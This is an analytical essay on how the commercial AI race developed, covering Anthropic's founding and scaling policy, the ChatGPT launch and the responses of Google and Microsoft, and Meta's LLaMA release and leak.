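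Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and he thinks companies would have built it themselves once it did. But he also says that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so his demonstration probably convinced some of them sooner. His team later refined the method for language models until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members then began building it into products.

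He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but conceded that he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Most follow-up work failed on GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models. He called this the best argument that the early work had made little difference, since safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. The remaining benefits, gaining experience and persuading researchers that the approach was practical, were smaller than he had hoped for in 2017.

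Christiano thought the stronger case against safety researchers was that they had helped train the language models themselves, and the evidence supports him. RLHF had a clear safety purpose, and its effect on sales is disputed. GPT-3 was a deliberate and very large increase in capability, and the plan to keep it from setting off a race depended on a company that was already looking for a product to sell.

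## Anthropic's founding and its move to the frontier, 2021–2026

Dario Amodei and six other senior staff resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them, Billy Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024). Several of the founders had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws. Anthropic became the third well-funded laboratory trying to build very powerful AI, after DeepMind and OpenAI, and few rivals knew more about training large language models.

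### Why the founders left OpenAI

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group believed models would keep getting better, almost without limit, as developers gave them more computing power. He said they also believed that computing power would not give a model good values, so developers had to work on safety too.

Distrust explains why the group needed a new company better than the two beliefs do, since OpenAI's leaders said they held both too. Someone who spoke to Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei said only that he and his co-founders trusted one another, and declined to comment when Perrigo asked whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI.

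OpenAI had begun in much the same way, with founders who did not trust Hassabis. Anthropic's founders had better grounds for their distrust because they had worked under Altman. Distrusting an employer is a reason to resign, but starting a competitor needs further justification. Some of Anthropic's early investors also had ties to the earlier labs. Altman had once proposed Dustin Moskovitz for OpenAI's governing board, and Jaan Tallinn had invested in DeepMind.

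The founders tried to avoid depending on one person's good character. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. They later gave the power to choose some of the directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Perrigo notes that power still lies with a small group that the public cannot hold to account.

### Why a safety company wanted frontier models

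Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also argues that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. According to the paper, some safety methods work only on large models, including debate and Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Finally, the paper argues that if large models are very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of the danger, which probably requires having such a model.

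Christiano's experience supports part of this, since most of his follow-up work on human feedback failed on GPT-3 and succeeded only on later models. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Staying at the frontier costs more with each generation of models. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, the 2024 model, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion that year, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation. Hardly anyone gives that much for research alone, so a laboratory that must always have a frontier model needs investors and customers, and it has to win the customers from other laboratories. The founders may not have foreseen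 how far this would draw them into commercial competition. Amodei told Fortune that when they started, they had no idea how they would make money.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. Perrigo reports that Amodei decided that summer, when the company had about 50 employees, not to release it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

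Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, and that in return "probably the world gained a few months", as NDTV reported.

Holding Claude back could have delayed the race by little more than a few months. By Perrigo's dating, ChatGPT launched about three months after Amodei's decision, and from then on holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race from starting. The delay was perhaps seven months if Anthropic could have released Claude as soon as it was trained. Either estimate assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, which is far from certain for a product from a little-known start-up.

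The unreleased model may also have led OpenAI to move faster. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before its executives decided to launch their own. If the rumours influenced that decision, Anthropic lost some of the time it had gained by withholding Claude, because word had spread that it had built the model.

Anthropic's explanations all date from after ChatGPT's success, when having held back looked noble. The best evidence of what Amodei intended beforehand comes from the writer Gwern, who discussed Anthropic's plans with him at some length in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, to avoid adding to a race. He disclosed the conversation in 2024, so his account is also a recollection, but he gave it to explain why people thought Anthropic had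 changed its policy, not to help the company.

Anthropic's restraint seems to have been real, and the company gave up a great deal for it, but it did not persuade OpenAI to do the same. In 2023, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published a report on costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender would lose something by going back on. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote the report, including a passage that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude. Altman complained to her that it made OpenAI look bad.

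### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

In April 2023, a month after Claude's release, TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. Anthropic predicted in the document that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

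Anthropic was asking for money on the grounds that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead to catch, which is an explicit reason to race. Companies exaggerate to investors, and "ten times more capable" has no clear meaning. Still, the pitch is hard to reconcile with *Core views on AI safety*, published the month before, in which Anthropic wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

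The investors' document received less attention than Claude 3, which came out in March 2024. Anthropic advertised it as setting new industry benchmarks and said that Opus, the largest version, beat competitors on most common tests. Some of the company's supporters felt deceived. Moskovitz, much like Gwern, had come away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with any launch. Employees later replied that this had been roughly their strategy for a while but never an explicit policy.

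Anthropic's defenders say critics have made far too much of one sentence in a long post. They are partly right, because Anthropic was explaining in that sentence why it rarely publishes research that would make AI more capable, and it made no promise there about products. But a few lines later Anthropic wrote that it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the same principle governed releases.

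There is no good evidence of a public promise, but there is fairly good evidence that Amodei left at least two well-informed people with the same false belief, and that this belief was useful to a young company seeking money and staff from people who feared a race. Even if he never meant to make a commitment, Anthropic should have corrected the impression before Claude 3 appeared, and it still didn't correct it when critics asked afterwards.

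Claude 3 probably did little to speed up AI by itself. GPT-4 was already a year old, and a newer version of it still beat Claude 3 Opus on some tests. One early user wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, but after trying it for a day decided that it did, at least a little.

Keeping the supposed promise would not have prevented much harm. If Anthropic had always released the second-best model, it would still have been close behind OpenAI, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. The dispute therefore matters more for whether people can trust Anthropic than for how fast the race went.

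### Products that rivals matched

Anthropic's coding products are better evidence that it intensified the race. In February 2025 it released a preview of Claude Code, an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. All three worked in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which applied the same idea to office documents.

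The dates suggest, but don't prove, that OpenAI and Google were responding to Anthropic. GitHub had been selling a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models since 2022, and several start-ups had coding agents before Claude Code. OpenAI and Google would surely have built coding agents eventually, but Anthropic probably made them hurry by showing how much people would pay for one. Fortune describes Anthropic as one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world and a leading rival to OpenAI and Google.

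Anthropic also brought new money into the race. By mid-2024 it had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Google already had DeepMind, but Amazon had no leading laboratory of its own. Its investment in Anthropic gave another of the world's richest companies a stake in the race, as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had done in 2019.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main defence is that a cautious competitor can make the others more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". If a leading company adopts a safeguard and still sells its products, rivals can no longer claim that the safeguard is impractical, and customers, employees and governments may start to expect it from everyone. A company far behind the frontier could not do this, because rivals could say its methods would fail on more powerful models. Amodei compared the decision to withhold Claude to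 a prisoner's dilemma in which the company that behaved responsibly lost out commercially. He told Perrigo he wanted to change the incentives to remove the dilemma.

The main test of this idea is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and listed the safeguards a model at each level would need. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those safeguards are not ready.

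Rivals copied the policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. This is true of OpenAI, which published its version in December 2023, but DeepMind took until May 2024. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such policies and say the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2025 Anthropic also began screening its most capable models' conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, and some companies have since introduced similar filters.

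Governments deserve part of the credit for companies' safety policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies pledged to write such policies at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Some of these policies would probably have appeared without Anthropic. But Anthropic wrote the first and gave the others something to copy, which is the best evidence for the race to the top.

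Copying a policy is also easier than following it when it hurts the company. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in Perrigo's profile that what these companies had set up "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

### Dropping the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

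The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was merely about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy in April 2025, which suggests that rivals may copy each other's exceptions as readily as their safeguards.

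Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It no longer promises to protect its models against theft by the most capable states on its own, and instead recommends that the whole industry do so. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not keep up, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to try seriously to match any rival with better protections at a similar cost, which helps only if another company goes first. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

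Kaplan's argument is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If Anthropic's example makes rivals more careful, a pause by Anthropic ought to influence them too, and Williams and Freund think it could have been a credible signal that pushed others to act. Both claims can hold only if rivals copy safeguards that burden them little and ignore those that burden them heavily. The record so far largely fits this pattern. Anthropic says its protections against biological and chemical misuse came at a reasonable cost, and others have adopted similar ones, but no company has agreed to pause because Anthropic once said it would. The race to the top may therefore work best for the safety measures that competition threatens least.

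As another part of its original case, Anthropic had hoped that studying frontier models would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models came close to the danger levels without clearly crossing them. They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests cannot show that it is high either. Laboratory trials with people might settle the question, but more powerful models come out before the trials end. Anthropic releases some of those models, so its pace is part of the reason the evidence arrives too late.

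Williams and Freund did not expect a pause, and they see the rewrite as more honest than keeping a promise the company would probably have broken. But they argue that if no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should press harder for laws that bind everyone. Its record on such laws is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken a safety bill, SB 1047, by removing the state's power to act before a harm occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down together, which fits the new policy, since Anthropic no longer promises to stop by itself.

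### Holding back again in 2026

Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a paper from CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, the company judged the model too good at breaking into computer systems for a general release. It gave selected technology companies access so that they could repair their defences before other developers had models as capable.

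This time other companies were also restricting their models. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article from later that month, which found that leading companies were increasingly limiting access to their most capable models and named GPT-Rosalind as another example. Anthropic may have made this easier by going first, but the companies also faced the same dangers at about the same time, and any developer has its own reasons to avoid helping criminals break into a bank. Restricting a model also slows a race much less than declining to build it. Rivals still learned that a model like Mythos was possible, and Anthropic could keep using it.

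### What would have happened without Anthropic

Anthropic did not start the race, because DeepMind and OpenAI were already competing when it was founded, and OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3. If Amodei's group had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers, people willing to argue against hasty launches, and perhaps a longer lead. But the group had already lost at least one such argument, over selling access to GPT-3, so a longer lead might not have made OpenAI more careful.

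The group could also have left and done safety research without training frontier models. They would have had to work on older systems or ask OpenAI and Google for access, and much of their research would have gone more slowly. But OpenAI would have had one fewer close competitor after 2023, and Amazon would have had to find another leading laboratory to back. Another company would probably have taken part of Anthropic's place by 2025, when demand for coding agents was clear. Few of the likely candidates would have published a scaling policy first, but none could have drawn as many safety researchers into building frontier models as Anthropic did.

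## The ChatGPT launch, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a public website on 30 November 2022, although its own staff were unimpressed by the chatbot. Anthropic had Claude at the time but had not released it. Within five months, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the big Chinese technology companies had all rushed out products or reorganised their work around large language models. Many people date the commercial AI race from ChatGPT's launch and blame OpenAI for it, partly because the company's own Charter had warned of a competitive race.

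### How OpenAI came to release it

ChatGPT contained little new technology. OpenAI had sold programmers access to GPT-3 since 2020, and the chatbot ran on an improved version, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. In the launch announcement, quoted in The Verge's *ChatGPT started a new kind of AI race* (2023), OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to an earlier instruction-following system and said it wanted users' feedback. The main difference was that anyone could now use such a model for free by typing into a box.

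OpenAI began building the chatbot in early 2022, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted, and the researchers thought they could tell from a conversation when an answer had gone wrong. But the outsiders who tested the chatbot weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but found it lacked the right data to train them. Greg Brockman told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot after that was close to a desperate last attempt, and that he had doubted it would work.

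The team disagreed about what to release and when. Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, while John Schulman argued for keeping it general. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4, a much better model already in development. They had reason to be nervous, because Meta had withdrawn its language model, Galactica, earlier that month after it produced false research.

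### Whether fear of a rival hurried the launch

The rumours about Anthropic's chatbot may explain why OpenAI didn't wait. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the rumours in The Atlantic in 2023, and wrote that OpenAI's leaders told staff in November 2022 that they would have to launch their own chatbot within weeks. Brockman gave Kahn an explanation that didn't involve Anthropic.

Both accounts can be true. The failure of the expert chatbots explains why OpenAI went back to the general one, and fear of Anthropic would explain why it did so before GPT-4 was ready. OpenAI's leaders also had a reason not to mention such a fear, since they had said for years that they wanted to avoid a race. But Hao and Warzel relied on what current and former employees told them about their bosses' motives, and some of those employees had fallen out with the bosses.

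OpenAI's behaviour earlier that year makes the story more believable. It had limited access to DALL-E 2, its image generator, for fear of misuse. A former employee told Kahn that the company quickly reversed this decision once Midjourney and Stability AI released competing products. OpenAI replied that it had opened DALL-E 2 only after careful testing. Forbes, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reported that excitement over Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was part of the background when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had shelved.

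OpenAI was also raising money when it launched ChatGPT, though the company told Kahn that this was a coincidence. Competition probably hurried the launch, but by a few months at most, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and could hardly have held back a chatbot much longer than that.

### What OpenAI expected and what it got

Some employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to the Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement. Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4 (Teo, *ChatGPT just turned one*).

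Most of these statements date from after ChatGPT's success, when modesty was attractive and carried no risk. How OpenAI handled the launch is better evidence. Altman predicted in his posts that day that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", but he also called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that the launch had happened. Helen Toner said in 2024 that she and other members of OpenAI's board had learned about it on Twitter, and OpenAI would probably have told them itself if it had expected ChatGPT to change the industry.

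OpenAI's leaders almost certainly did not intend to set off a race on this scale. But the launch seems to have received less scrutiny than a major product would have because it was labelled a "research preview". The non-profit board was meant to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its commercial interests, but according to Toner it had no chance to discuss the launch, the most important commercial decision the company had made.

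The best-known measure of ChatGPT's success is an estimate by the investment bank UBS that 100 million people used it in January 2023. UBS's analysts wrote that they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. They used web-traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which put the January average at about 13 million visitors a day, more than twice the December level. The estimate is rough, because Similarweb infers traffic from samples and other indirect data, and might count someone twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) attributed the figure only to "some estimates". OpenAI claimed 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so UBS either had the scale about right or was a few months early. The difference mattered little to the race, because competitors believed the number.

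### How Google and Microsoft responded

Google reacted first. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", the company's term for an emergency that takes priority over other work. It is not certain who gave the order. The newspaper did not name its source, but swyx, in *Every Google vs OpenAI Argument, Dissected*, found a deleted post that predated the article and pointed to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

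Google feared for its search engine, which had more than 90% of the market and brought in about 60% of the company's revenue. Search engines earn money by showing advertisements next to links, and people need those links less when a chatbot answers their questions. Google already had a powerful chatbot called LaMDA, but had hesitated to release it because misuse could damage the company's reputation.

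In January the Times reported that Google planned to release 20 AI products and demonstrate a search engine with a chat interface that year. According to an internal presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. This is the most direct evidence that ChatGPT made a competitor less cautious. The risks were probably closer to embarrassing answers than to the loss of control that worries Armstrong and colleagues, but a company that accepts one kind of risk under pressure may also accept others.

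On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest more in OpenAI, reportedly up to $10 billion. OpenAI badly needed the money. The documents Kahn saw forecast revenue of less than $30 million for 2022 and a loss of $544.5 million. In return for its investment, once OpenAI's first investors had their money back, Microsoft would receive 75% of the profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion.

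On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Bing had about 3% of the search market, so Microsoft had little to lose by disrupting the business. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that day that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. Pichai had promised the previous week that the public would get Google's latest AI "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Bard was at first available only to selected testers, then opened to the public on 21 March. Pichai later compared the launch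 to racing a souped-up Honda Civic against sports cars (Techzine, *The tables have turned*).

On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it was merging its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. Hao says panicked executives made this decision because they wanted one team to build a competitor to OpenAI's models. That competitor became Gemini. DeepMind's founders had earlier tried to leave Google, but their laboratory was now responsible for the company's main commercial AI model.

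According to Hao, Mark Zuckerberg deeply regretted having stayed out of large language models, and in February 2023 he set up a group at Meta to build products with them. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March, and Alibaba followed in April. Both Chinese companies had trained large models before, but only as one research project among many. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models eagerly only after they concluded from ChatGPT that they could earn the money back.

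### What was already on its way

Some of these responses were under way before ChatGPT was released. Newspapers reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was negotiating a new investment in OpenAI. Microsoft had also invested $2 billion since 2019 without announcing it. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model the previous summer, which convinced his team to rebuild the search engine. Microsoft would therefore probably have challenged Google with a chatbot in 2023 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's popularity may have increased the investment and brought forward the launch of the new Bing.

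Google's plans are harder to establish. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in 2025, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes him as saying that the product still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the launch of Google's chatbot forward by only a few months.

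Pichai had an obvious interest in saying that Google was nearly ready, but some evidence supports him. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, and from that August it let small groups of the public try limited versions of LaMDA. But Google took almost four months to open Bard to the public even while treating the matter as an emergency, and what it released was weak. It would surely have taken longer without the emergency. swyx also mentions internal studies finding that running such a model for all of Google's users would have to become at least ten times cheaper. A launch later in 2023 or in 2024 seems more likely than one in spring 2023.

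City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that Pichai said in the same talk that he was excited by the launch "because I knew the window had shifted". Google had held back because it thought people would not forgive a famous company for a chatbot that made things up. ChatGPT often made things up, and millions of people used it anyway. By going first, OpenAI reduced the risk to other companies' reputations of releasing an unreliable product.

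Before ChatGPT, executives could read the scaling laws and still doubt that anyone would pay for a large language model. The launch settled that question, and Google's leaders accepted Jeff Dean's plan for one giant model only afterward. Armstrong and colleagues worried about teams learning too much about one another's capabilities, but Google's researchers already knew roughly what OpenAI could do. New evidence of customer demand persuaded the people who controlled the budgets.

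The ChatGPT launch greatly intensified the AI race but did not start it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing, and somebody would have released a popular chatbot before long. The launch led the richest companies in the world to make language models their main priority sooner than they otherwise would have.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI's defenders say that releasing AI in small steps is safer than keeping it in a laboratory until it is very powerful. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told Kahn that OpenAI wanted to "minimize the shock impact on society". She also argued that developers can't predict how people will use a model. OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but the most common abuse was advertising spam. It also hadn't expected writing computer code to become one of GPT-3's most popular uses.

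Altman made a broader version of the argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He wrote that a gradual transition would give the public, governments and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation. He also thought reaching AGI sooner might be safer, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning unused computing capacity that lets capability jump suddenly once developers use it.

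Applied to ChatGPT, the argument is that by late 2022 language models could do much more than most people realised, and that the public would soon have found out anyway from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI itself. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, which it had finished training that August, people would have first encountered a more capable system and been more surprised.

The launch did prompt institutions to respond to AI while the system was still too weak to do much damage. Within two months, school districts in New York, Baltimore and Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT on their networks. Some Australian universities said they would return to supervised exams, and the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written by the chatbot because so many were plausible but wrong. These reactions were sensible or at least harmless. Governments also began to pay attention, and Yudkowsky found in 2023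 that the press would listen to his call for a halt. A research paper is unlikely to have had the same effect.

But the lessons Murati described came from GPT-3, and OpenAI had at first admitted GPT-3's users from a waiting list. A company can learn how people misuse a model from several thousand users, but teaching society about AI takes a much larger audience, which OpenAI did not expect to have. According to Capital Brief, the aim was to "drip feed awareness" to the public, and a hundred thousand users would have fit that aim. If OpenAI's leaders did not expect to alert the world to AI, they can't claim much credit for doing so, and critics can't say that they meant to start a race.

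More seriously, the argument treats the speed of AI development as fixed. ChatGPT gave people practice with a weak system, but it also attracted the money and competition that produced stronger systems faster. The same objection applies to the compute overhang argument. Releasing a product can use up spare computing capacity, but ChatGPT's success led companies to build far more capacity.

The defence is strongest for the months between November 2022 and the launch of GPT-4, when people had a little extra time to prepare for something that was coming anyway, and weaker for the years that followed. Society gained on balance only if it adapted faster than the technology sped up, and Altman's essay offered no way to measure either.

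### How to divide the blame

Some of the loudest critics of the launch were concerned with what users might do with ChatGPT, not with a race. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that language models can be made reliable, warned Kahn about a flood of misinformation. Maya Horowitz of the cybersecurity company Check Point said her team had got ChatGPT to write every stage of a cyberattack. These concerns would apply equally if OpenAI had no competitors.

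OpenAI has a fairly good excuse for the effect of the 30 November launch on the race, because it was releasing a modest improvement on technology it already sold and expected little attention. Its next decisions are harder to excuse. By mid-December its leaders knew how popular ChatGPT was, and by January they knew that Google was alarmed. They could have limited new accounts or held back the next model while they pressed for regulation. Instead, they opened a waiting list for a paid version in January and forecast revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024.

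In *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hao told Hendrix (2023) that ChatGPT had divided OpenAI's employees. Those who wanted to build products saw a remarkable demonstration of what they could sell. Their more cautious colleagues saw 100 million people using the system in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. Altman and Brockman sided with the first group. Ilya Sutskever increasingly sided with the second, so OpenAI's leaders heard the case for slowing down from their own chief scientist. Hao thinks this split led to the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although the board had not explained its reasons when she spoke.

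Of the three companies' chief executives, only Microsoft's Satya Nadella openly said he wanted to provoke a competitor. He was talking about search engines, and there is no sign that he thought he was making a catastrophe more likely. But he wanted Google to hurry, and Google did. Microsoft also had less need to race than either of the others, since it was earning $85 billion a year before tax and had almost no search business to protect. The trouble with Sydney, Bing's chatbot, suggests Microsoft had hurried too. OpenAI shares the blame for Bing because it supplied the model.

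swyx puts the responsibility on Google instead. "Sundar Pichai's 'Code Red' has birthed AI Moloch", he wrote about two months after the launch, using Scott Alexander's name for competition that drives everyone to a result nobody wants. His own list of reasons why Google need not have panicked supports the accusation. Google had more researchers, better chips, more data and over four billion users, most of whom had never heard of OpenAI. It could have afforded to let a competitor embarrass itself for a year.

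Google's later recovery is further evidence that being second in 2023 was not fatal. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Altman responded on 1 December by declaring a "code red" of his own. He told OpenAI's staff that it was a critical time for ChatGPT, postponed other projects, including advertising, and promised a new model the following week. ChatGPT still had about 800 million weekly users. But Google caught up after merging its laboratories and spending enormous sums, and a slower response might have failed.

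Pichai can reasonably reply that he did not choose the contest. Google had held back LaMDA, as Anthropic had held back Claude, and changed course because others had moved. Google is therefore less to blame than a company that moves first, but it is still responsible for its decision to accept more risk. OpenAI deserves the most blame for the timing, because Google declared its emergency before Microsoft had announced anything. Microsoft is more to blame than OpenAI for turning Google's alarm into a public contest, in which Microsoft and Google presented their chatbots a day apart.

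## Open-weight releases from LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1

Meta responded to ChatGPT differently from Google and Microsoft, by announcing on 24 February 2023 a family of language models, LLaMA, that researchers could apply to download. About a week later, anyone could get a copy. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step. A week later, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Critics think releases like these bring new competitors into the AI race and make it harder to stop. Defenders think that without them, a few companies would own the technology.

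### What a published model gives to rivals

Training a large language model takes thousands of expensive chips, but the result is a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own computers and train it further for much less than it cost to make. A research paper helps a rival less, because the rival still has to collect data and pay for the training. Customers who use a model through a company's website never get the file, so the company can watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, ban people or withdraw the model.

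A company that publishes a model's weights gives up those powers for good. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that people can copy the weights, pass them on and run the model where nobody can monitor them. They can also often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. AISI lists benefits too. A hospital, for instance, could use such a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and safety researchers can examine its inner workings.

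### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. They had trained small models, which take less computing power to run, on far more text than usual.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the model's weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that banned commercial use. The stated purpose was to let people without large amounts of computing power study problems such as bias and false claims. But Touvron and colleagues also hoped the release would "accelerate" the development of large language models.

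*Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race* (Wagner and Bass, 2023) presented LLaMA as Meta's answer to OpenAI. Wanting to answer OpenAI may explain the publicity, but the work probably began before ChatGPT came out, because Touvron and colleagues estimated that they had used Meta's chips for about five months.

On 3 March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The programmer shawwn noticed that the leaker had accidentally included a working download link from Meta, and said so publicly. Meta shut off the link within two hours. It took shawwn 90 minutes to put a full copy on another company's servers. Meta sent legal notices to get links removed, but could do nothing about the copies people already had.

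Ten days after the leak, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023), from Stanford University, showed how cheaply others could build on LLaMA. The team spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples of instructions and responses with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Training the smallest LLaMA model on these examples to produce Alpaca took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

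Alpaca was cheap because others had already paid for most of its development. The Stanford team used 24 chip-hours to train it, while Meta had used about 82,000 to train the underlying LLaMA model. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), team member Tatsunori Hashimoto credited LLaMA with much of Alpaca's performance and did not expect the project to change how companies competed. Alpaca's near-tie with OpenAI's model was also misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that models trained like Alpaca copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy, which fooled human judges.

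A Google engineer thought the leak mattered far more. In April 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", because hobbyists were improving LLaMA for a few hundred dollars and would overtake both companies. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) names him as Luke Sernau. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* but disagreed with it, and the best closed models have stayed ahead since. Sernau wanted Google to publish some of its own weights, so not everyone at Google responded to the leak by wanting to race harder. He called Meta the one clear winner, because outsiders were now improving its design for free.

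### Why Meta kept publishing

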